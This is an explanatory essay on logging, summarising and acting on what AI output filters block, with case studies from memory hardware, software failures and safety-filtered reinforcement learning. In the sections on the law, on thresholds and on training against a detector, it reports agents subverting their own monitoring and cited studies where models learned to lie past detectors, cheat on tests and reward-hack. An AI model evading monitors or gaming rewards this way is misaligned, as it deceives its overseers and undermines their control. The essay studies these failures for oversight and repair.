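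California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

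The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not require harm, so a developer could have to report an attempt that hurt nobody. But the law reserves "catastrophic" for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An agent that weakens its monitoring and then denies it would meet part of this definition, but the developer would also have to judge whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk on that scale.

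New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Both deadlines depend on the developer discovering the incident, and neither law requires developers to read their block logs. From 2027, California must also publish an anonymised annual summary of the incident reports it receives. The summary will cover harm and serious deception, but a company whose filter caught every bad draft would have no incidents to report, however often its model failed.

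## What a filter should report

AI companies are largely free to decide what their filters record, but reliability engineers have long held that a component that masks an error should always have a way to report it. Saltzer and Kaashoek advise designers to check how many errors a system is masking and so "keep track of the distance to the edge of the cliff". They write that a fault-tolerant system usually breaks down because failures became more common and nobody noticed until the protection ran out, not because it had too little protection.

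The system therefore has to log its failures, and somebody has to read the log. Saltzer and Kaashoek think getting somebody to read it is harder, because people are reluctant to put effort into checking something that seems to work.

### What reporting is worth

Computer memory provides some of the best evidence that the effort is worthwhile. A server's memory module often has nine chips, eight for data and one for check bits. The check bits form a code that can correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two. *XED* (Nair, Sridharan and Qureshi, 2016) shows that the ninth chip becomes almost useless when each chip also corrects its own single-bit errors without reporting them. Most of the remaining failures are large, such as the loss of a whole row or bank of cells, and the module's code is too weak to correct them.

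Their design uses the same nine chips, but the ninth stores parity bits. Each parity bit is 1 if an odd number of the matching bits in the other chips are 1, and 0 otherwise. If any one chip fails, the memory controller can work out its data from the rest. For example, if three chips hold 1, 0 and 1, the parity bit is 0. If the third chip then fails, its bit must have been 1, because a 0 would have made the parity bit 1.

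This works only if the controller can identify the faulty chip. Parity can't do that, but the chip's own error checker usually detects the error. In XED, a chip that detects an error sends a preset 64-bit pattern, called a catch-word, in place of its data. The controller recognises the pattern, ignores that chip and rebuilds its data from the others. The signal needs no extra wires or bandwidth. Real data should match the catch-word by chance only about once in 3.2 million years per chip, and when they do, the controller rebuilds the same data.

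Nair and colleagues simulated seven years of operation for a billion memory systems, using failure rates from a study of real machines. Systems with XED were 172 times less likely to fail than systems with the standard code, and about four times less likely to fail than systems with a scheme that reads 18 chips at once. The figure of 172 was not measured on working servers, and it depends on how often whole rows and banks fail. Reporting alone did not produce this improvement, because the controller could use the signal only if the ninth chip held the information needed for a repair.

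Schroeder and Pinheiro studied memory errors in most of Google's servers between 2006 and 2008. About a third of the machines had at least one corrected error a year. Uncorrectable errors were much rarer, but when one occurred, Google shut down the machine and replaced the memory module. An uncorrectable error was between 27 and more than 400 times as likely in a month with corrected errors as in a month without, depending on the type of machine. Between 65 and 80 per cent of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected one in the same month.

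Corrected errors were still a weak reason to replace a module. After a corrected error, the chance of an uncorrectable one was only 0.1 to 2.3 per cent a month, so Google would have had to replace about 43 to 1,000 modules to avoid one uncorrectable error that month. The study concludes that early replacement might be worth the price only where downtime is very expensive. A company with a filter can respond more cheaply by reading the recorded draft before it decides whether to repair anything.

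The errors were also concentrated. Among modules with any corrected errors, the worst fifth produced more than 94 per cent of the total, and modules that had one error were far more likely to have another. Schroeder and Pinheiro infer that lasting defects, rather than passing events such as cosmic rays, caused most of the errors. A model's bad tendencies also last, and if its blocked drafts are similarly concentrated, a developer who sorts them by likely cause may find that a few faults explain most of them.

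However, 20 to 35 per cent of the uncorrectable errors occurred without a corrected error in the same month. Similarly, if a filter misses every bad draft that a fault produces, developers will get no warning of that fault from the log of blocked drafts.

Memory makers have since adopted a limited form of reporting. Current chips still correct errors internally, as *Cerberus* (2026) describes, but DDR5, a recent generation of memory, can also count the errors it finds when it scans its own cells. Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists two ways of counting, by words with errors or by rows with errors. A filter's log needs a similar distinction, because a thousand blocked outputs could come from one fault or from hundreds.

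DDR5 memory hides any error count below a threshold, and the lowest setting is 256 errors per gigabit. On a 16-gigabit chip, an engineer could not tell zero errors from 4,095. The threshold keeps a few weak cells from cluttering the log, but it also hides the start of any increase. An output filter should record every output it blocks and apply thresholds only to the alarms.

Counts also leave out useful detail. In *Exploring Error Bits for Memory Failure Prediction*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the pattern of wrong bits is strongly correlated with uncorrectable errors. Existing prediction methods mostly relied on corrected errors and didn't make full use of those patterns. For a filter, the equivalent of the pattern is the text of the draft, which a count doesn't record.

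### The record of a single block

A filter should save a record every time it blocks, edits, replaces or regenerates a draft. Someone who reads the record later should be able to judge whether the draft was bad and try to make the model produce it again.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The draft, marked if incomplete | What did the model do wrong? |
| The prompt, instructions, earlier messages and source documents | Was the draft wrong in this context? |
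| The rule that applied, the score and the threshold | Why did the filter act, and how close was the decision? |
| The action taken and the delivered output | What did the user receive? |
| The number of retries and each rejected draft | Does this prompt regularly cause trouble? |
| The model's version and settings | Which model has the fault? |
| The filter's version | Would an earlier filter have acted differently? |
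| The time, product and language | Where do similar blocks cluster? |

In the case of the town councillor, the record would contain the user's question, the sentence about prison and bribes, and the rule against unsupported criminal accusations. It might also show the filter's score of 0.93 and the threshold of 0.80. A developer could then put the same question to the same model a hundred times to find out how often it makes the accusation. If the record held only the rule's name, the developer would know that the model had made an accusation, but wouldn't have the question needed to run this test.

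The filter should also save its score for every draft it lets through. These scores take up only a few megabytes per million drafts. To review near misses, the company must also keep the text of the highest-scoring drafts that got through.

One objection to saving blocked drafts is that they include the worst things a model has written, and some, such as instructions for making a pathogen, would be worth stealing. The company can keep such text in a separate encrypted store, let a few qualified reviewers read it, and delete it once they have described the fault. Anthropic already limits human access to retained conversations in a similar way. Restricting access makes a leak less likely, but it can also keep out the people who train the model, so the reviewers have to describe the fault well enough for those people to work from the description.

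The councillor's record is less dangerous, but it preserves a false accusation against a real person. The company should remove her name once reviewers no longer need it to reproduce the fault.

### When a customer forbids storage

Some customers' contracts forbid the model's provider from storing prompts or outputs, but the filter may still run on their traffic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary arrangement in which eligible businesses can use Claude Fable 5.2 without data retention while the company's real-time classifiers still check all traffic. A classifier could therefore stop a bad draft that Anthropic never stores.

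Customers have good reasons for these contracts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-industry group, whose roster includes security chiefs from Goldman Sachs and Citi, spent months working with Anthropic on the conditions a major bank would need. They wanted to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data.

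A bank can keep the full record and send the model's developer only a limited report. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that Private Safety Processing handles suspected misuse this way. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more.

In XED, the controller could rebuild the data from parity once a signal identified the faulty chip. A model developer can't rebuild a draft from a category and a severity, but it has the model, so a narrow description of the topic might be enough to reproduce similar failures. If OpenAI learned that one version of a model often invented criminal records for local politicians, its staff could write their own questions about local politicians, run them with the filter off and study the drafts, all without reading any customer's conversations.

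Encryption can keep a customer's data private even from the company that does the checking. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, consider an office agent that may read internal prices but may send buyers only the public version of a quotation. An outside service would normally need to see the confidential prices to check an e-mail from this agent. In their system, SealCall, the customer's own software turns the proposed action and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The outside service compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, and only the customer can decrypt the result.

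SealCall scored 0.84 on F1 across 1,252 test cases. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In one typical configuration, each encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds. The system can protect confidential data during a check, but the outside service can't read the result, so the customer would still have to report the agent's mistakes.

One compromise is for a filter to report aggregates. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups similar conversations and summarises each group. To test its safety classifiers, the company had a Claude model rate how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5. It then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to mistakes. The classifiers had often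 flagged advice on CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method relies on the Claude model's ratings, which Anthropic treated as correct for the comparison.

Clio is much less useful for rare faults. It finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it would miss a single extreme case. Its privacy protections can also hide groups of conversations about some public figures. If a model invented a crime by one councillor, Clio would probably miss it for both reasons. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its policies, it drops some of these protections and lets a few authorised staff link results to individual accounts, so it evidently found anonymous totals insufficient for that work.

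### A monthly summary

Nobody can keep track of a model by reading thousands of records, so the company also needs a regular summary. The example below uses the same rates as before: one draft in a thousand is bad, the filter stops 99 per cent of bad drafts, and it blocks one acceptable draft in a thousand.

| Entry | October | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts written and drafts checked | 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 | Did any drafts bypass the filter? |
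| Changes to the model or filter | None | Could an update explain a difference? |
| Blocks for invented claims about people | 800, of which 240 serious | What kinds of failure occur, and how bad are they? |
| Blocks for private data | 700, of which 90 serious | As above |
| Blocks for dangerous instructions | 489, of which 39 serious | As above |
| Random sample of blocks | 400 reviewed, 201 false | How many blocks were mistakes? |
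| Delivered outputs with the highest scores | 10,000 reviewed, 8 bad | What did the filter narrowly miss? |
| Random sample of delivered outputs | 600 reviewed, none bad | Could the filter be missing something entirely? |
| Seeded bad drafts | 297 of 300 stopped | Does the filter still work? |
| Fixed set of 10,000 difficult prompts, run without the filter | 100 bad drafts | Has the model changed? |

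The review of 400 blocks suggests that the filter stopped about 990 bad drafts, and probably between 900 and 1,080. The number it missed is much less certain. Reviewers found eight, so that is the minimum. The seeded tests suggest about 10, and probably fewer than 26, but only if real bad drafts resemble the seeded ones. The random sample of 600 outputs contained no bad ones, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent, or about 5,000 in a million.

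A company should publish both the 10 and the 5,000, with the assumption behind each, though it will be tempted to leave out the 5,000. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot called Ash, is similarly cautious. Clinicians did a blinded review of 600 randomly chosen conversations, and the study reports an upper bound on the rate of missed cases instead of a single estimate. Its main analysis used the same judge model and instructions for conversations from September and December 2025, so a change in the judge could not explain a difference between the two months.

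### Telling the causes apart

Suppose November's figures differ from October's. The table shows what a reader would expect to see after each of several changes, ignoring random variation.

| What happened | Blocks | Correct blocks among 400 reviewed | Bad outputs among the 10,000 highest-scoring | Seeded drafts stopped, out of 300 | Bad drafts from the fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1,989 | 199 | 8 | 297 | 100 |
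| The model became three times worse | 3,967 | 299 | 24 | 297 | 300 |
| The filter's recall fell to 97% | 1,969 | 197 | 24 | 291 | 100 |
| Users asked more harmless questions that look suspicious | 2,988 | 133 | 8 | 297 | 100 |
| Users asked more questions that the model answers badly | 3,967 | 299 | 24 | 297 | 100 |
| The filter stopped working | 0 | None to review | No usable scores | 0 | 100 |

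The developer needs the fixed prompts to tell whether the model has become worse or users are asking harder questions. Before a local election, for example, many more people might ask about obscure candidates, and the number of invented accusations would rise even though the model had not changed. Steady results on the fixed prompts would save the developer from searching the latest update for a cause. The developer should still act, because the fault was already there in October and people are now encountering it three times as often.

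A small loss of recall shows up in the seeded tests and the high-scoring outputs. If the company writes 300 new seeded drafts each month, a filter with 99 per cent recall will miss nine or more of them in fewer than one month in 200. If it reuses the old drafts, even a small drop shows something has changed, but the team may gradually tune the filter to those 300. A mixture of old and new drafts is probably best.

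The seeded tests can also reveal a filter that has failed in only one language. If the 300 drafts include 30 in each of ten languages, such a filter will stop about 267, and nearly all the misses will be in the same language. The summary should therefore break down the seeded results by language and type of failure.

Real monthly data will be harder to interpret than the table. If a developer updates its model and its filter in the same week, several columns may change at once. The developer can separate the effects by running the old and new models on the fixed prompts, then passing both sets of drafts through each filter, old and new.

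### Thresholds that require action

On the Boeing 777, a maintenance message that required no repair stayed in the records for months. A summary can suffer the same fate unless the company decides in advance which results require action, who must act and by when. For the example chatbot, the rules might be:

- If any draft bypasses the filter, or every seeded draft in one language gets through, the engineer on duty must fix the filter or suspend the affected service within an hour.
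- If the filter stops fewer than 292 of the 300 seeded drafts, the head of the filter team must find out why within a week.
- If the fixed prompts produce more than 130 bad drafts, the person in charge of training the model must open an investigation. Chance alone would rarely push the number that high from an average of 100.
- If an agent tries to disable its own monitoring, a named safety reviewer must read the record the same day, even if it happens only once.

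Each rule should name a person and a deputy, because everyone on a team can leave a warning for somebody else to deal with. The person who has to act should not be able to raise the threshold alone. Thresholds for the model should depend only on correct blocks. Otherwise, a rise in false blocks would send the training team looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

The most practical objection is that there would be too many blocked drafts to read, but a company can review a random sample. At the example's rates, a service with 100 million drafts a day would block 198,900 of them. If each took a minute to read, reading them all would require more than 400 full-time reviewers. Reading a random sample of 400 would take less than seven hours, and the company could use it to estimate the share of false blocks almost as precisely for the large service as for the small one.

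However, a fault that caused ten of those 198,900 blocks has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. Reviewers can raise that chance by sampling from every language, topic and severity level, as well as from the whole log.

Software can also help reviewers decide what to read first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes a method that ranks alarms for human review without changing the monitor's decisions. If the ranking is wrong, a reviewer may waste time or see an important case late, but any action the monitor blocked stays blocked. This is safer than letting a second model dismiss alarms automatically.

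### Who should see what

The people who use a report need different parts of it.

| Reader | Should see | Should not routinely see |
|---|---|---|
| User | That a filter withheld, changed or replaced something, a broad reason, and how to object | The bad draft or its score |
| Product builder | Full records for its own product, and the summary | Other customers' data, or the most dangerous text |
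| Model developer | Full records from its own service where contracts allow; otherwise counts by topic, severity and model version, with any examples customers share | Customers' text without their agreement |
| Regulator | The summary, the methods behind it, and every threshold crossed | Private conversations, except in a restricted inspection |

Users need to know about successful corrections as well as refusals. If a filter changes "Kevin" to "Jane" in a medical summary, a doctor who sees a note about the correction may check the rest of the summary more carefully. The note can help the developer too, because the doctor may find a mistake that the filter missed.

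Detailed reports could help attackers. Someone who could see the filter's score could send many versions of a forbidden request and keep the changes that lowered the score. A refusal without a score reveals much less, although an attacker can still learn from repeated attempts. Giving scores only to product builders doesn't remove the danger, since an attacker could sign up as one. The company might therefore delay exact scores for everyone except customers whose identity it has checked.

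Public summaries can use broad categories and leave out unrepaired weaknesses, but they don't need to conceal that a filter misses things. Ippolito's team found several ways around Copilot's filter even though GitHub had not published how it worked.

Companies may also be reluctant to collect evidence against themselves. If the councillor sued, a company with a log of several hundred invented claims about people would find it hard to argue that it had been unaware, while a company without a log might truthfully say that it didn't know. Saltzer and Kaashoek record Butler Lampson's observation that the parties who decide how much failure detection to build "do not always have the same interests". The companies with the worst faults may have the most to lose from a good log, so voluntary reporting is likely to leave out some of the cases that matter most.

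A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring the same basic summary from every large provider. It should not treat a high number of blocks as misconduct, because a filter with better recall stops more bad drafts. A company that reports 990 blocks may be much safer than one that reports none. Penalties based on the count would also encourage companies to define "bad" narrowly. The regulator could make that harder by supplying some of the seeded drafts and checking how many the filter stopped.

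## Turning reports into repairs

A report of a failure is useful only if somebody responds to it correctly, and ordinary software often fails at this step. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. They call 48 of these catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access. In 44 of the 48 (92 per cent), the software detected and explicitly signalled a non-fatal error, but the code meant to handle the error did so incorrectly.

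A quarter of the catastrophic failures happened because the error-handling code ignored the error, a group in which Yuan and colleagues include code that only logs it. In one case, the database HBase tried to split a section of a table that had grown too large. It removed the old section's entry, failed to create the new ones, logged "split failed" and carried on, so users lost data. In another, a programmer had written only a log message and the comment "TODO" where the code should have handled a rare error. When the error occurred, it took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

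The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often programs ignore an error without consequences. But incorrect error handling was much rarer among the less serious failures, at 25 per cent, which suggests that mishandling errors helps turn small problems into large ones.

In the same study, the logs recorded every event needed to trigger 84 per cent of the failures, and developers could reproduce 77 per cent of the failures with a unit test, a short program that checks one piece of software. None of the failures depended on the particular contents of a user's data. The main difficulty was finding the relevant log entries, because even a minimal reproduction of a failure typically produced 824 messages.

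### From a block log to a repaired model

To repair a language model, a developer has to group the blocked drafts, reproduce them with the filter off, find the cause, change it, and retest both the model alone and the whole system. The case of the town councillor, which uses invented figures, shows how this might work.

In the October summary, the filter blocked 800 drafts for invented claims about people. At a minute each, reviewers could read them all in about 13 hours. Suppose they confirm that 400 are bad, and 300 of those accuse a local politician of a crime. The filter's categories are only a starting point for grouping drafts by fault, because the same fault can produce drafts that break several rules. For example, the filter might log a draft under private data if it gives the politician both a false conviction and a false home address.

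The developer then turns off the filter and asks the model about invented local politicians, so any accusation must be false and the test doesn't need a real person's name. Each type of question needs many drafts, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a question produces an accusation 6 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 50 drafts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

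To find the cause, the developer changes one thing at a time and collects 1,000 drafts for each version.

| What the developer tests, with the filter off | Drafts containing an accusation |
|---|---|
| The product as customers use it | 60 |
| The same, without the product's instructions to the model | 58 |
| The same, without the web search tool | 61 |
| The same, with the model as it was before reinforcement learning | 4 |

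The differences among the first three results could be due to chance, but the rise from 4 in the earlier version of the model to 60 suggests that the reward is the cause. The developer checks this by scoring pairs of answers, as OpenAI did with the goblins, and finds that the reward gives a higher score to the answer with the accusation in 140 of 200 pairs. If removing the instructions had cut the number sharply, the cause might have been a line telling the model to mention controversies. If removing search had cut it sharply, the tool might have been returning pages about people with the same name. If the earlier version had been just as bad, the developer would have looked at the model's original training data.

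A reward can plausibly have this effect. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write one-paragraph biographies of historical figures and rewarded it for detail, correctness and quality. The model learned to add many details at the expense of correctness, which earned it a higher total score.

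In the councillor's case, the developer changes the reward so that an unsupported accusation lowers it more than the extra detail raises it, then repeats the reinforcement learning, starting from the earlier version of the model. A company that only built the product can't retrain the model. It can change its instructions or its search tool, but if that doesn't fix the problem, it has to send its test to the model's developer.

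If the repaired model makes 3 accusations in 1,000 drafts about a new set of invented politicians, the true rate could still be as high as about 8 in 1,000. The developer should also ask about surgeons and head teachers, in case the repair covers only politicians. The test should include politicians who really do have criminal convictions, because a model that never mentioned crime would pass the original test. Some prompts should resemble those from other products that use the model, since misbehaviour can survive in formats that the usual tests leave out. The developer then turns the filter back on and measures its recall and false blocks again, as after any change to the model. The developer can reuse the questions to test every later model.

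### Agents that learn behind a filter

The closest controlled evidence about how a filter affects learning comes from reinforcement learning for robots and vehicles. A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one, often the closest available. Researchers can then remove the filter and see how the agent behaves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways to use such a filter. If engineers add it only after training, the agent may never learn to act safely. If they use it during training, the agent may come to rely on it. They can also have the agent learn from the corrections, for instance by penalising it for each one.

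In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained agents to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight. Their filter predicted whether an action could take the drone outside its limits and, if so, made the smallest change that would prevent this. The training data paired the agent's proposed action with the result of the corrected action, so the agent could learn about a correction only through a penalty that grew with the correction's size. The researchers varied the weight of this penalty, trained each version five times, and tested it from 100 starting points, with a maximum possible score of 250.

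| Training | Average score with the filter | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A developer who tested only the complete system would pick a weight of 1, which gave the best score with the filter and a very poor one without it. A weight of 10 lowers the score with the filter by about three points and appears to remove the model's dependence on the filter, although the scores without the filter varied widely around their average.

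The score measures only how closely the drone followed its path, which ran slightly outside the permitted area. That helps explain why agents trained without a filter scored higher when nothing enforced the limits. Every version broke the limits without the filter, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even after training with penalties.

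An earlier and larger study suggests that dependence on the filter is common but not inevitable. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft and tested them with and without a filter. In one set of results from a two-dimensional docking simulation, agents trained with a filter but no penalty docked successfully 92 per cent of the time with the filter and 34 per cent without it. For agents trained with a penalty, the drop was smaller, from 73 to 46 per cent. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did as well without the filter as with it, and on the pendulum task agents did not become dependent even without a penalty. Agents that learned from the corrected action instead of their own also did worse without the filter in the two-dimensional task.

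*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reach a goal without hitting obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. Agents trained with only a filter succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with the filter on, but 38.7 per cent with it off. Agents that had never had a filter did better than that, succeeding 51.4 per cent of the time. Agents trained with both a filter and a penalty succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time with the filter on and 92.7 per cent with it off.

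The penalty probably explains most of that last figure, because agents trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. Training with the filter as well helped more when the researchers added random disturbances to the agents' movements. Without a filter, agents trained with both then succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for those trained with the penalty alone.

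A language model could become dependent on a filter in a similar way if its developer scored the text during training after the filter had corrected it. The model would get full marks for writing "Kevin" whenever the filter changed the name to "Jane". A filter added after training can't cause this dependence or teach the model anything.

These results don't necessarily support penalising a language model for every block. The robots' filters used known physics to calculate whether an action was safe, whereas a language-model filter makes a fallible judgement about text.

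### Training against a detector

If a developer penalises every draft that a filter flags, the model can raise its score by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the filter misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with a lie detector that read a model's internal activations. To imitate reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector warns them, they gave 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie.

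Suppose the detector caught a share t of lies at random. A lie would then earn an average of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. Yet under one common training method, models lied in over 85 per cent of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies. The misses weren't random, and the models learned to lie in ways that the detector missed.

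When the detector caught enough lies, the same method produced honest models. Keeping the model close to an honest starting version also helped. A different method, which trained the model on a fixed set of answers instead of its own attempts, held the rate of lying below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies, along with separate monitoring that is not used in training.

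Newer experiments cast doubt on choosing a detector by its accuracy alone. Wong and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B programming tasks in which it could cheat on the tests, and penalised it when a detector flagged cheating. The model still learned to cheat in most runs. They also simulated detectors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70 per cent accuracy, these worked at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training had been the same or higher, because the model could find no pattern to exploit in random mistakes.

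How the developer uses a detector also matters. With detectors that read the model's activations, dropping flagged answers from training led to less evasion than penalising them, although some models still learned to cheat. In the biography task, a more capable judge model with a lower threshold for flagging suppressed the invented facts completely. Wong and colleagues still conclude that monitoring can't replace careful design of the training task. They tested only one small model. A larger one might evade detectors more skilfully, but its developer might also have better detectors.

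The councillor repair avoids much of this problem because the developer knows that every accusation against an invented politician is false, and so doesn't need the filter's scores to identify errors. For other faults, people can confirm that the blocked drafts are faulty and write better answers for the model to learn from. If the developer does use the filter's scores in training, a later fall in blocks is no longer good evidence of a repair.

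Developers therefore need some detectors and test cases that they never use in training. An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why with a calculation. Suppose 10 in 100 training methods produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90 per cent of well-behaved models and 10 per cent of the others. If the developer saves the test until the end, 9 good models and 9 bad ones will pass, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being good. If the developer trains against the test and it is easy to get around, almost every model will pass, so the chance that a passing model is good stays at about 10 per cent.

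Commenters on the essay object that training methods may succeed or fail together. If none of them works, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a false pass. With the same test, the chance that at least one of 20 bad models passes is 88 per cent. A developer who tries many repairs should therefore count the attempts and confirm any success on fresh cases. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful kept out of it, and that this choice determines what developers can still measure.

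Holding a detector out of training isn't enough if it resembles the one used in training. In the first three runs that Wong and colleagues checked, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three judge models not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Court records or human reviewers would be a more independent check. Someone outside the training team should hold the reserved cases and replace any that the team has seen.

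### When to keep the filter and leave the fault

Repairing every fault is unrealistic. Yuan and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to eliminate all the initial faults in large data centres, which is why the code that handles errors matters. There is even a mathematical case for relying on a filter permanently. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent trained behind a filter, without knowing about it, can eventually perform as well as the best safe agent. The proof requires a filter that stops every unsafe action and no safe one, never changes, and stays in place after training. No language-model filter is that accurate, and companies often change filters or reuse models without them.

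A company can still reasonably leave a fault in place if repairing it is impossible or would do more damage than the fault. For example, no model will have reliable information about everyone, and a company that builds on someone else's model can't retrain it. A company can also leave a fault that does little harm, such as a tendency to mention goblins, as long as the harm would stay small if the filter failed or another product used the model without the filter.

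Filters sometimes block drafts that a user's attack produced. The developer may fix the weakness that the attack exposed, but the filter has to stay because people will invent other attacks. If ordinary questions start to produce the same bad drafts, the developer should treat the drafts as a fault to repair.

The repaired model in the councillor example still makes about 3 false accusations in 1,000 drafts. If users ask 5,000 questions about obscure politicians each month, it will make about 15, and if the filter catches 13 of those, users will see the other two. That harm isn't small, so the company could justify leaving the remaining fault only with extra protection and while it prepares another repair. It should record that decision.

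| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault | The model invents crimes by local politicians |
| Rate without the filter | 3 in 1,000 test drafts, and possibly as many as 8 |
| What users receive | About two false accusations a month, before extra protection |
| Reason for leaving it | The next round of training is four months away |
| Extra protection | The product withholds any criminal accusation without a source |
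| Where the decision applies | This chatbot, with its current model, filter and tools |
| When to reconsider early | Any complaint from a person accused, a doubling of such questions, or a change to the model, filter or tools |
| Who is responsible | A named person and a deputy |
| Review date | 1 March |

This record should have an owner and a review date, both of which were missing from the "TODO" that brought down 4,000 machines. Anyone who wants to reuse the model or remove the filter should have to read the record. The owner should rerun the tests before the review date. If nobody renews the decision by then, the chatbot should stop answering questions about local politicians' criminal records until somebody does.
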